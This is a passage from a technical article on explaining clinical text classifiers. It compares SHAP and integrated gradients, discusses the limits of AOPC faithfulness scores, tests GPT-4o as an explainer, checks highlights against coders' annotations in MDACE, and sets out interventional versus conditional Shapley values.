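Both simple models then score 1. The limits differ widely between real models. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest achievable AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

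Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models and five datasets of ordinary text. Normalising the AOPC scores often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. For comprehensiveness on news articles, the rank correlation between the models' rankings before and after normalisation was only 0.25. The ranking of methods within one model changed far less, with a correlation of 0.90 on the same articles. Raw AOPC is therefore usually good enough for choosing between SHAP and integrated gradients for a given classifier, but not for claiming that one hospital's classifier is easier to explain than another's. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had used raw AOPC to compare models.

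The dementia study also compares its three models without normalisation. Nobody has calculated the best score a ranking could achieve for each model, so the gap between −0.092 and +0.122 doesn't measure how much less faithful the prompt-based model's highlights are.

For clinical notes, the main obstacle is computing time. Calculating the exact limits requires trying every possible order of the tokens, which is feasible only for very short texts. An approximate search took about 10 minutes for a 512-token text on a powerful graphics processor, and the time grows with the square of the length. At that rate, a record of 8,192 tokens, the maximum length in Bakumenko and colleagues' mortality model, would take about 43 hours.

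## Why do SHAP and integrated gradients disagree on the same text?

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues used AOPC to compare SHAP with integrated gradients (IG) on a single classifier, which is a fair use of the metric. The two methods did equally well, but they often gave the same token very different scores.

### A tie on the test

The classifier, a BERT variant called BioLinkBERT, uses the text of a medical study to predict whether its methods are rigorous. These texts are research literature, so they lack most of the shorthand and copied passages found in hospital patient notes.

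Zhou and colleagues chose 200 studies spread evenly over the model's predicted probabilities, so many were uncertain cases. The model's accuracy was 70.5% on this sample, compared with 87.9% on its full validation set. They scored all 80,901 tokens with Partition SHAP and IG. They adapted AOPC by masking tokens with positive and negative scores separately, because masking evidence against "rigorous" should raise its probability. They also tested the language model GPT-4o as an explainer.

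| Explainer | AOPC, all tokens | Supporting tokens | Opposing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| IG | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, given only token positions | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, given the tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

IG did better on supporting tokens and SHAP on opposing ones, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly in both cases. Across all tokens, the correlation between SHAP and IG scores was 0.367. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.192, so the methods put about 60% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Leaving out the studies the model misclassified made no notable difference.

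SHAP and integrated gradients agreed more closely when attributions were averaged across texts than they did on single texts. Among tokens that occurred at least ten times, both methods highlighted terms for study design, such as "cohort", "pilot" and "blind". A developer who wants a summary of the model may therefore learn much the same from either method, but someone reading a single highlighted text may learn different things from each.

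Such weak agreement is common. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attribution methods on a small transformer and five datasets of ordinary text. Kendall's correlation between IG and LIME ranged from 0.11 to 0.29. In the dementia study, SHAP and IG often disagreed even on the sign of a token's average score.

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* compares the 20 tokens ranked highest by each of five methods, including SHAP but not integrated gradients. On average, two methods shared eight or nine of their 20 tokens. All five selected "metastatic" in an abstract about a facial melanoma, but no token was selected by all five in an abstract from the vague category "general pathological conditions". The paper suggests treating disagreement as a warning that a prediction is unreliable, but all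 the abstracts it compares were classified correctly. It also compares only one abstract per category, so the disagreement could be due to the category or to the particular text.

### GPT-4o as an explainer

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a language model could work out attributions by running its own masking experiments. GPT-4o first masked each token individually and received the classifier's new outputs. In ten further rounds, it chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask, with all earlier results available. Finally, it scored the tokens in batches of 20. In one version it received only the number of tokens, and in the other it also received the tokens themselves and the criteria for rigour.

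Both versions did poorly. Their scores had almost no correlation with those of SHAP or IG, and masking the tokens they marked as opposing evidence lowered the probability of "rigorous" instead of raising it. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had confused plus and minus, but reversing all the signs made the overall AOPC negative.

GPT-4o had more masking results than SHAP, including the effect of each token by itself, so a lack of data can't explain its failure. An ordinary program could have ranked the tokens by their individual effects, and comparing that ranking with GPT-4o's would have shown how much GPT-4o lost in processing the results. GPT-4o's explanations also cost about one dollar per text and took the longest to produce. The version tested dates from November 2024 and received no worked examples, so newer models or better prompts may improve the results.

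### Why the test misses the disagreement

AOPC is insensitive to most of the ranking. Suppose 200 tokens in a text have positive scores, but only "randomized" and "blind" affect the output, each lowering the probability by 0.30 when masked. A method that ranks them first and second gets an AOPC of 0.599, and one that ranks them fifth and tenth gets 0.581. The other 198 tokens can be in any order without changing either result, but they strongly affect a correlation computed over all tokens.

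Repeated evidence has a similar effect. Suppose the probability is 0.80 if "randomized" or "randomly" is visible and 0.10 if both are hidden. Masking the first of the two changes nothing and masking the second lowers the probability by 0.70, so the test result is the same whichever comes first. SHAP gives each word +0.35. IG may divide the credit differently, because it also depends on how the network responds when both words are only partly present. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible) for the two words, and let the network compute

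$$0.10 + 0.70 \cdot \min(1,\; 2a + b)$$

This gives the right output for every combination of hidden and visible words. Along IG's straight line, the output rises until both words are one third present and then stays flat. During the rise, "randomized" contributes twice as much as "randomly", so IG gives "randomized" +0.467 and "randomly" +0.233.

### Baselines and chunks

Some of the disagreement in Zhou and colleagues' study probably comes from their settings. IG compared each text with padding, while SHAP normally replaces words with mask tokens, and a different baseline can even change the sign of a score. The predicted probability of "rigorous" for padding was 11.7%, well below the 41.5% share of rigorous studies in the sample. Zhou and colleagues warn that this may inflate the IG scores of supporting tokens.

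The way SHAP groups tokens may matter even more. SHAP used only 86 masked versions of a 512-token text. Splitting a chunk in two requires at least one new version, so SHAP can't have divided the text into many more than 86 chunks, averaging about six tokens each. All tokens in a chunk get the same SHAP score, while IG scores every token separately.

A simple calculation shows how much this can lower the correlation. Suppose SHAP and IG agree perfectly on the total for each chunk, and the IG scores of tokens within a chunk are unrelated to each other. Averaging within chunks then preserves only 86/512 of the variance in the scores, so the correlation between the methods is

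$$\sqrt{86/512} \approx 0.41$$

This is close to the observed 0.367. The match may be partly a coincidence, because neighbouring tokens often have related scores and SHAP can split important passages more finely, both of which would raise the correlation. Still, much of the apparent disagreement could come from how the methods divide credit within short passages. Summing the IG scores over SHAP's chunks before comparing the methods would test this.

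### Between real inputs

SHAP and IG can disagree even with the same baseline, no grouping and exact calculations. The earlier function for "denies chest pain" gave identical scores under both methods. A small change to it is enough to separate them:

$$f(n,p) = 0.10 + 0.70p - 0.65n^2p$$

As before, $n$ stands for "denies" and $p$ for "chest pain". Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the output is the same as before for every combination of hidden and visible words. SHAP uses only these outputs and still gives +0.375 and −0.325. IG also uses the points in between, where both variables equal $\alpha$:

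$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{chest pain}} = \int_0^1 (0.70 - 0.65\alpha^2)\, d\alpha = +0.483, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{\text{denies}} = \int_0^1 (-1.30\alpha^2)\, d\alpha = -0.433$$

Squaring $p$ instead of $n$ moves the scores in the other direction.

| Last term of the function | SHAP: chest pain, denies | IG: chest pain, denies |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.65np$ | +0.375, −0.325 | +0.375, −0.325 |
| $-0.65n^2p$ | +0.375, −0.325 | +0.483, −0.433 |
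| $-0.65np^2$ | +0.375, −0.325 | +0.267, −0.217 |

The scores in every row add up to 0.05, so a completeness check can't distinguish the rows. A deletion test can't either, because it hides whole words and doesn't evaluate the model at the points in between. Higher powers can bring the IG score of "denies" arbitrarily close to 0 or to −0.65.

The three functions are different networks, and IG correctly gives them different attributions. But they differ at inputs where "denies" is half present, which no clinician can write. This is a disadvantage of IG for a doctor who wants to know how the wording affected the prediction. SHAP does not use such inputs, but it does use notes with missing words, which are also unrealistic.

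### Noise in the explainer and the model

Some versions of SHAP can give different explanations when rerun on the same model and case. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated SHAP with new random samples of 100 background cases. In one example, a model predicted a loan refusal with high confidence, but the top three features from two runs had none in common. They used tabular data, including a small diabetes dataset, rather than text. This kind of noise probably explains little of the disagreement that Zhou and colleagues found, because SHAP with a fixed mask token uses no background sample and IG involves no random sampling.

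Attributions also vary with small changes in wording. *Evaluating sentiment analysis models in healthcare* uses two health-related datasets to measure how much slight changes to the input alter the list of top tokens. The lists from SHAP and LIME changed more than those from integrated gradients.

Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change its explanations, even if its accuracy stays the same. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models on ordinary text for each of several tasks and compared those with similar accuracy. They explained the models' outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. When the classes differed only in whether a sentence contained "John" or "James", the explanations were almost identical across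 models. When random words replaced "James", the models had to recognise the second class by the absence of "John". For sentences in that second class, the correlation between one model's explanation and the average of the others fell to about 0.7.

A model may predict low risk mainly because a clinical note contains no alarming terms, and no token represents their absence. The attribution scores for such a note may then depend more on the training seed than the scores for a note that contains "intubated".

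*Signal or noise?* reports a similar test on models that read electrocardiograms. The average correlation between explanations from models with different random starting values ranged from 0.29 for the least consistent method to 0.82 for the most consistent. There is less evidence on seeds for medical text. In the dementia study, the average IG score for "cookies" varied widely across the five seeds.

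*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features carry overlapping information, as neighbouring words often do. In a preliminary test that used attention weights instead of SHAP or IG, the order of 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs was unstable across five fine-tuning seeds. Longer training did not reduce this share.

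### Is one of the methods wrong?

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same baseline, the same definition of a missing feature, and the same path or way of perturbing the input. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects the researchers' choices. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, then comparing the baselines, and then measuring each method's approximation error using much more computation. They consider a disagreement substantive only if it remains after these checks.

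By this standard, the correlation of 0.367 is not yet evidence that SHAP or IG is wrong. The methods used different baselines and, in effect, different units. Zhou and colleagues calculated SHAP scores from logits but don't specify the output scale for IG, and they didn't rerun either method with a larger compute budget.

Sarpong and Commey's principle is sound, but it can excuse too much. Software presents both kinds of score as the reason for a prediction, and a doctor who sees "denies" in pale blue under one method and dark blue under the other cannot tell that the methods measure different things. A method can also be wrong about a specific question, such as what would happen without the word "denies". The SHAP score is half of the true change, and the IG score for the squared function is two thirds of it. Deleting the word and running the model again gives the exact answer.

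Agreement between two methods also proves little about whether they are correct, because methods that share a calculation can share its errors. In Neely and colleagues' study, one of the closest matches was between integrated gradients (IG) and a version of SHAP built on IG, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.55. Neely and colleagues therefore advise against validating a new method by its correlation with an established one.

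### Does averaging help?

Averaging repeated runs of one method reduces random noise, but consistent scores can still be biased. Hwang and colleagues found that using cluster centres as the background made SHAP scores more consistent between runs, but could also move them far from the scores calculated with the full training data.

Averaging SHAP and IG is harder to justify, because the differences caused by baselines, chunks and paths aren't random and need not cancel. The scores must at least be on the same scale, or the method with the larger numbers will dominate the average. If the model gives different outputs for the two baselines, the averaged scores add up to the note's output minus the mean of the two baseline outputs, which may not be a meaningful comparison.

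Averaging the two methods' scores gives some protection against choosing the worse method. For any measure based on squared error, such as infidelity, the error of the averaged scores is no greater than the mean of the two methods' errors. In the example with $n^2$, when each word's score is used to predict the effect of deleting that word, the mean squared error is 0.106 for SHAP, 0.117 for IG and 0.109 for their average. The average beats IG but not SHAP, so a developer who can test both methods on the question at hand should use the better one.

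## What does it prove when the highlights match medical knowledge?

When SHAP and integrated gradients highlight different tokens in a note, a doctor may trust the highlights that look more medical. Many papers on clinical classifiers make this comparison more formally, by checking the top-ranked tokens against expert annotations or a guideline. A close match makes an explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the model reasons like a doctor, because a model that only counts words can produce a list that looks just as medical.

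### How to score agreement with experts

Medical coding provides the best data for such comparisons. Human coders read the notes and assign codes, mostly from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), often using software that suggests codes and shows the text supporting them.

*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) was the first public dataset of such supporting text. Professional coders went through the notes of 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, assigned codes from scratch and highlighted the words that justified each code. They marked 3,934 passages, averaging about two tokens each. To save time, they highlighted only enough evidence to support each code and could ignore further mentions of the same disease. A second team coded 52 of the stays for doctors' fees and tried to highlight all the evidence, marking 5,563 passages.

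Researchers then measure how much a model's highlights overlap with the coders'. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted tokens that the coder also marked, and recall is the share of the coder's marked tokens that the model also highlighted. F1 combines the two. For example, a note might mention "bilateral pleural effusions" (fluid around both lungs) when the coder marked only "effusions".

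| The model highlights | Token F1 | Exact passage | Token F1, ignoring position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "effusions" | 1.00 | yes | 1.00 |
| "pleural effusions" | 0.67 | no | 0.67 |
| "effusions" in a later sentence | 0.00 | no | 1.00 |

The choice of measure matters just as much on real notes. The best method Cheng and colleagues tested had an F1 of 43% for tokens, 57% when position was ignored and 28% for exact passages. Ignoring position is fairer if the coder marked only one of several mentions, but it can also count a wrong token as correct, such as "hr" meaning "hour" when the coder marked "hr" meaning "heart rate".

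Experts also disagree with each other. Before starting, the coders in each team independently annotated the same three charts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.53 in the first team and 0.24 in the second. After the coders discussed their differences, it rose to 0.97 and 0.96. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which uses MDACE to evaluate a coding system, cites only the later figures. Those figures show that coders can settle their differences, but they don't show that two coders working independently would mark the same words.

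*Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated ICD Coding* (2018) gives a better idea of what a model could achieve, because it also measured how much doctors agree with each other. Three doctors independently marked the key evidence in 25 cases. On average, the overlap between two doctors' text highlights was only 0.28, where 1 means identical highlights. The overlap between the model and a doctor was 0.18, which is low but about two thirds of the overlap between doctors.

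Sparse annotations can also make good highlights look wrong. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), Li, Schlegel and colleagues therefore had medical professionals annotate 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries more thoroughly. Their dataset has 36 annotated passages per document, compared with 14 in MDACE, and includes indirect evidence such as medications.

### More plausible highlights from the same model

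In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) used MDACE to test whether highlights could become more plausible without costly annotations. They trained a transformer called PLM-ICD in five ways, with ten random seeds each, and compared its highlights with the coders' on 61 discharge summaries.

They also introduced a new attribution method, AttInGrad, which multiplies two scores for each token:

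$$\text{score}_i = a_i \cdot \lVert x_i \odot \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_2$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention weight, which shows how heavily the model's last step draws on the token's position. The second factor is the length of the vector produced by multiplying the token's embedding $x_i$, element by element, by the gradient of the output $f$. A token needs high values for both factors to rank near the top. Neither factor can be negative, so AttInGrad can't mark a word as evidence against a code.

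The following table gives the token F1 in percent for four of the five ways of training.

| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Trained on coders' evidence | Gradient regularisation | Token masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 42.2 | 37.7 | 37.0 |
| Input × gradient | 31.6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 32.2 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 43.0 | 41.2 | 41.9 |

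AttInGrad came first in every column. With ordinary training, it also left only 3% of codes without any highlighted token, compared with 21% for attention.

The last two columns show forms of adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients, and token masking teaches the model to predict the codes with about 90% of the tokens hidden. Both made the gradient-based highlights slightly more plausible. The gain for input × gradient is probably real, given how little the results varied between seeds, but AttInGrad hardly changed. A third form, which adds worst-case noise to the embeddings, did not help. Edin and colleagues suspected that the more robust models relied on fewer irrelevant words, but they could not confirm this without a perfect attribution method.

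Training on the coders' evidence improved attention by 5.6 points and the gradient-based methods by less than half a point. If the model had learned to use more relevant words, all the methods should have improved. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that this training mainly corrected flaws in the attention scores and left the model's logic largely unchanged.

Plausibility can even improve without any change to the model. About 32% of the tokens in the test notes contain no letters or digits, compared with 6% in the coders' evidence. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised the F1 of attention from 36.5% to 40.2%. The scores on punctuation may not have been noise, because Edin and colleagues think the model may store information about the text at those positions.

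### What "80% overlap" includes

In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) looked at the same models from a user's point of view. They took the best model trained on the coders' evidence and the best one trained without it, and used AttInGrad to explain 586 cases in which human coders had assigned a code. They argued that a highlight can help a coder without matching exactly, so they also counted proximate matches, in which the highlights include at least one token of every marked passage and none is more than ten tokens away.

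The model trained on evidence found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of the cases. This is a generous standard, since "peptic" alone would count for "peptic ulcer disease". The figure covers all 586 cases, although the model's probability reached the 50% threshold for assigning the code in only 374 of them. It leaves out codes that the model assigned wrongly, because the coders had marked no evidence for them.

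Two of the researchers compared the 20% of highlights that did not match with the coders' words and judged that about half had the same meaning, though they had only basic medical knowledge and did not look at the context. The coders' own highlights can be odd too. For a history of smoking, one coder marked only "in the distant past".

Whether a highlighted drug name counts as correct depends on the annotation rules. The models sometimes highlighted "acyclovir" along with "shingles", or "ACE" (a type of blood pressure drug) along with "hypertension". Beckh and colleagues ask whether this is sensible evidence or an unwanted correlation. Li and colleagues accept medications as evidence, so such a highlight could count as correct under their rules. MDACE usually has a single passage per code, so the same highlight would normally count as an error there.

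### Ten terms from Chinese progress notes

Comparing top tokens with a guideline takes much less work than annotating thousands of passages. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is a recent example. Severely ill patients can develop stomach bleeding, and doctors often prescribe acid-suppressing drugs to prevent it. The classifier is designed to find notes that mention a valid reason for prescribing them.

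Two pharmacists labelled 3,695 notes from 66 patients according to a national guideline with 14 criteria. The best of seven models was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and used weighted counts of single words and word pairs as input. On 571 notes from ten other patients, it had an F1 of 0.727, compared with 0.628 for a Chinese version of BERT. Jiang and colleagues then matched the ten terms with the largest average absolute SHAP scores to the guideline.

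| Match with the guideline | Terms |
|---|---|
| Direct | anticoagulation, trauma |
| Indirect | fracture, bleeding, injury, cerebral infarction, infection, anti-infection, postoperative |
| Indirect or an artefact | meniscus injury |

Nine of the ten terms have at least an indirect match, but this is weak evidence of medical understanding. The pharmacists had labelled a note as positive if its text met one of the guideline's criteria, so words from those criteria were bound to predict the labels. The indirect matches are also loose. "Infection" counts as a match for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and "postoperative" counts as a match for operations of more than three hours, although clinicians also use it after minor procedures. Many other common hospital words would probably match at least one of the 14 criteria just as well, but Jiang and colleagues did not check how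 many.

The researchers were worried by "meniscus injury", usually a minor knee problem, because it suggests that the model ignores severity. Whether it does depends on whether the term raised or lowered the prediction. A ranking by absolute score includes both kinds of term, and it would be sensible for a model to treat a knee injury as a reason against preventive drugs. The ranking also comes from just ten patients, and patients in this study had 56 notes each on average, so a single patient with a knee injury could have put the term on the list.

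The error review is more informative than the ranking. A brain scan report mentioned a suspected small bleed around the brain, and the model gave the report a probability of 0.990. Jiang and colleagues think the word "bleeding" triggered this, although the guideline's bleeding criterion is a history of bleeding in the digestive tract. The example is a little less clear than they suggest, because another criterion covers strokes and a bleed around the brain is often classed as one.

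In the second, clearer example, a note recorded an operation that started at 13:00 and ended at 18:00. Five hours is well over the three-hour limit, but the model gave the note a probability of 0.040. It could not subtract one time from the other. Simple hand-written rules flagged this note but missed 36 of the 68 positive notes in the test set, while CatBoost missed only 16. Keyword statistics can therefore be useful for screening even when the model captures very little of the notes' meaning.

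### What else can pass the test

A list of medical terms is evidence of medical reasoning only if a model without such reasoning would produce a different list. *Explaining care need assessment surveys* (Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues, 2025) compared a bag-of-words model with a German medical BERT. Both were trained on 72,680 applications for long-term care to predict how much help people needed in areas such as mobility and memory. One of the researchers then judged whether each model's top phrases belonged to the right area. With the best settings, 87% of BERT's phrases did, as did 75% of the bag-of-words model's, even though that model ignores almost all word order.

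Integrated gradients produced the best-rated list. But when Şerbetci and colleagues removed its top-ranked tokens from the texts, BERT's predictions changed about as much as when they removed random tokens. The researcher's approval therefore did not show how well the list described the model.

Some methods produce plausible highlights without using the model. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), a doctor rated text snippets that four methods had chosen for 100 predicted codes. One method chose the words that most resembled the code's official title. It had an advantage because the researchers left out cases in which no words resembled the title. The rating data did not record which method had produced each snippet, so *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) reconstructed the pairings. In the reconstruction, title matching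 and the model's own attention swapped places in the ranking, so we can't tell from the ratings which was more convincing.

Language models now find supporting passages much better than title matching does. Li and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2 Flash a patient's notes and a code, and asked it for the supporting passages. Its answers agreed well with the human annotations, but they did not explain the coding model, which Gemini had never examined. Li and colleagues then trained coding models to highlight the same passages. The models' highlights became more plausible, as one would expect when the highlights are a training target.

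Ranked lists also obscure how a model handles negation. In the "denies chest pain" example, the symptom had a large positive score whether or not the model accounted for the negation, and only the score of "denies" showed the difference. Miok and colleagues filtered function words out of their LIME rankings, which removes even that evidence when the negating word is "no". Timing is just as hard to see, because "stroke" is a single entry in the list whether the stroke happened this morning or in 2009.

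Filtering before training, by contrast, limits what a model can learn. Jiang and colleagues used a general list of Chinese stop words, which are common words that developers often discard. If the list contained words for "no", their model could not have learned to use them, but its top terms would look just as medical.

Even a numerical score of clinical relevance is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that reads coded health-record events, such as diagnoses and measurements, instead of notes. They trained a smaller transformer to imitate it and applied SHAP to the imitation. For long hospital stays, 31% of the resulting events (2,257 of 7,296) were established clinical predictors, and for transfers to intensive care, 27% were (1,985 of 7,305). The researchers conclude that the explanations align well with clinical knowledge.

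Those percentages could also be no better than chance. The most frequent events were heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, which staff record many times a day. If such measurements make up 31% of all events in the records, a random selection would also score 31%. Huang and colleagues do not report what share they make up. They also acknowledge that the imitation doesn't fully match the original model, so even a high score would be weak evidence about the original.

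### Checking what a word means to the model

A pharmacist knows what "bleeding" means, but a highlight on the word doesn't show what the model takes it to mean. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, argue that people tend to fill this gap with their own expectations. An explanation has semantic match if what a person reads into it corresponds to what it actually captures. They propose checking this with two questions:

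- Does every case with a similar explanation fit the person's interpretation?
- Does every case that fits the interpretation produce a similar explanation?

Suppose the pharmacist believes the Chinese model recognises a history of bleeding in the digestive tract. To answer the first question, she would collect notes in which "bleeding" has a high score and check whether they all record such a history. The brain scan report is a counterexample. To answer the second, she would look for notes that describe the same history in other words, such as "black stools", and check whether the model highlights those words. A model that only matches keywords would probably fail both checks.

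Cinà and colleagues consider the problem most serious for images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. In a table of measurements, "systolic blood pressure" has a clear meaning, so a clinician can at least judge whether it deserves a high score. They place text somewhere between images and tables. "Intubated" is fairly clear as a whole word, but the meaning of "no" or "tub" depends on the words or word pieces around it.

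A follow-up, *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023), turns the two questions into measurements. The user states a hypothesis about the explanations, and the software measures how closely the explanations cluster around examples that satisfy it and whether they separate those examples from the rest. A test on ordinary text used two BERT models trained to answer questions from passages. The answer was always in the first sentence of one model's training passages, while the answers were spread evenly through the other's. The hypothesis was that the first sentence receives at least half of the total SHAP contribution. Only the first model's explanations fitted this hypothesis consistently, so the method distinguished the biased model from the unbiased one.

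This worked partly because the researchers knew which bias to look for. With a clinical model, someone first has to think of the right hypothesis, and the results can change with how it is worded. The method also assumes that the SHAP scores are faithful to the model. Still, a developer could use it to check a specific worry across thousands of notes, such as whether phrases like "denies chest pain" consistently have a total score close to zero. That would be much more informative than reading a few well-chosen examples.

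### What a medical coder needs

Much of this criticism matters less to a medical coder, who has to find the passage that supports a code. There are more than 140,000 possible codes, and a typical discharge summary in MDACE has around 2,000 words. If the software suggests a code for endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, and highlights "MSSA endocarditis", the coder can read the sentence and decide whether it justifies the code. That decision doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its suggestion, so a passage found by Gemini would be just as useful as one found by the coding model's own attributions.

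For this purpose, plausibility is the right measure, and a proximate match may be good enough. Beckh and colleagues recommend highlighting whole words, since a coder may not recognise "pirin" as part of "aspirin". They also suggest removing duplicate highlights if coders don't want to see the same disease marked in four places.

A highlight can help a coder find relevant text without fully justifying the code. A highlighted "pneumonia" on the first page may look convincing even if a later paragraph rules the disease out. Edin and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful highlights could persuade coders to accept wrong codes. Tests on MDACE can't measure this danger because they leave out the codes that the model assigned wrongly. Beckh and colleagues ask researchers to at least report how many such codes there were. A more direct test would be to show coders a mix of right and wrong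 suggestions, with and without highlights, and count how many wrong ones they accept.

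## Does a high attribution mean that the token, or what it describes, is a cause?

A medical coder can use a highlight without knowing why the model produced it. A doctor who sees +1.60 beside "intubated" is more likely to read the word as a cause, which could mean any of three things:

- Changing the word would change the model's output.
- The model uses the fact behind the word as a doctor would, as a sign that the patient cannot breathe safely alone.
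- Intubation, or the illness that led to it, makes the patient more likely to die.

SHAP and integrated gradients (IG) come closest to measuring how the output depends on the word, but their scores can still differ greatly from the effect of any edit a doctor might have in mind.

### One score, three models

Suppose a model reads discharge summaries and estimates the risk of death within a year. It outputs 0.80 if the summary contains "metastatic", "oncology" or both, and 0.10 otherwise. In a summary with both words, each gets a Shapley value of 0.35, like "randomized" and "randomly" in the earlier example, but deleting just one of them leaves the output at 0.80.

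Two very different models would give the words the same scores.

| Model | Neither word | One word | Both words | Score of each word | Change after deleting one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.35 | 0 |
| The words add up | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.80 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| The model needs both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.35 | −0.70 |

In a two-word note, a word's Shapley value is the average of its effect when added to an empty note and its effect when deleted from the full one, so a score of 0.35 doesn't show how large the effect of deleting it is. This problem is worse in longer notes, because the effect of deleting a token from the full text has a weight of only $1/d$ in a note of $d$ tokens, or 1/512 in a note of 512 tokens.

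A token with a score of zero can also affect the output. Suppose "discharge" by itself lowers a predicted risk from 0.30 to 0.10, because most patients who leave hospital are recovering. "Hospice" alone gives 0.50, and the two words together give 0.70. Adding "discharge" first lowers the risk by 0.20, and adding it after "hospice" raises the risk by 0.20, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is zero. Deleting "discharge" from the full note would still lower the risk from 0.70 to 0.50.

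Deleting words one at a time can miss redundant evidence, as it does with repeated text. The model that needs only one of the words "metastatic" and "oncology" gives the same result when either is deleted alone. Neither word is therefore a cause under the "but-for" test often used in law, by which something is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. Deleting words in groups addresses this problem. Testing every combination of the ten top-ranked words takes 1,023 runs of the model, which is feasible for a single note.

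### Words that occur together

In that example, the two words are interchangeable to the model. Words can also be redundant in the notes without being interchangeable to the model. For example, a model might use "metastatic" but not "oncology", in a hospital where half the notes contain both words and half contain neither. Whether "oncology" gets a nonzero score then depends on how SHAP fills in the words it hides.

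Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish two versions. If $x_T$ stands for the visible features and $X_{\bar{T}}$ for the hidden ones, the value of the visible set is either

$$v_{\text{int}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})\bigr] \qquad \text{or} \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}}) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr]$$

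Interventional SHAP, on the left, draws the hidden features from all cases, regardless of the visible features. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that share the visible features. If the classifier outputs 0.80 when a note contains "metastatic" and 0.10 when it doesn't, the two versions give the following results for a note that contains both words.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
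| Value with no word visible | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Value with only "metastatic" visible | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Value with only "oncology" visible | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Value with both visible | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score of "metastatic" | +0.35 | +0.175 |
| Score of "oncology" | 0 | +0.175 |

Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to "oncology", a word the model never uses, because its presence in these notes implies that "metastatic" is there too. Janzing and colleagues use an example of the same form and conclude that the conditional version is wrong for explaining a model. They argue from the mathematics of causal inference, which distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. Setting one input of a program does not change the others, and this is what the interventional formula describes.

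Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but used interventional ones as an approximation because they are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages are the right quantity and that later attempts to "improve" the approximation were a mistake. In their tests on linear models, where the true contributions are known, the interventional scores were closer to the truth, especially for features the model did not use.

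To score "oncology", interventional SHAP runs the model on notes that contain one word without the other. This hospital has no such notes, so the model's output for them may depend on accidents of training. Conditional SHAP avoids such notes and measures how informative a word is about the output. But the interventional version is better for a developer who wants to know whether the model uses a word. SHAP's text software is also closer to the interventional version, since its mask token does not depend on the visible words.

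Janzing and colleagues make a causal claim only about the computation, in which the inputs cause the output. Their argument needs no other causal knowledge, and it does not address how the features affect each other in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also counts indirect effects, in which setting one feature changes others. For clinical notes, that would require a causal account of how illness, treatment and documentation influence one another, which researchers usually lack.

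### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The examples with two words might look like rare exceptions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one feature changes a little, for example whether the output rises or falls, and who sees only the attribution scores. Their main theorem has three conditions:

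- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and IG meet both requirements.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

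Under these conditions, any rule for answering the user's question from the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

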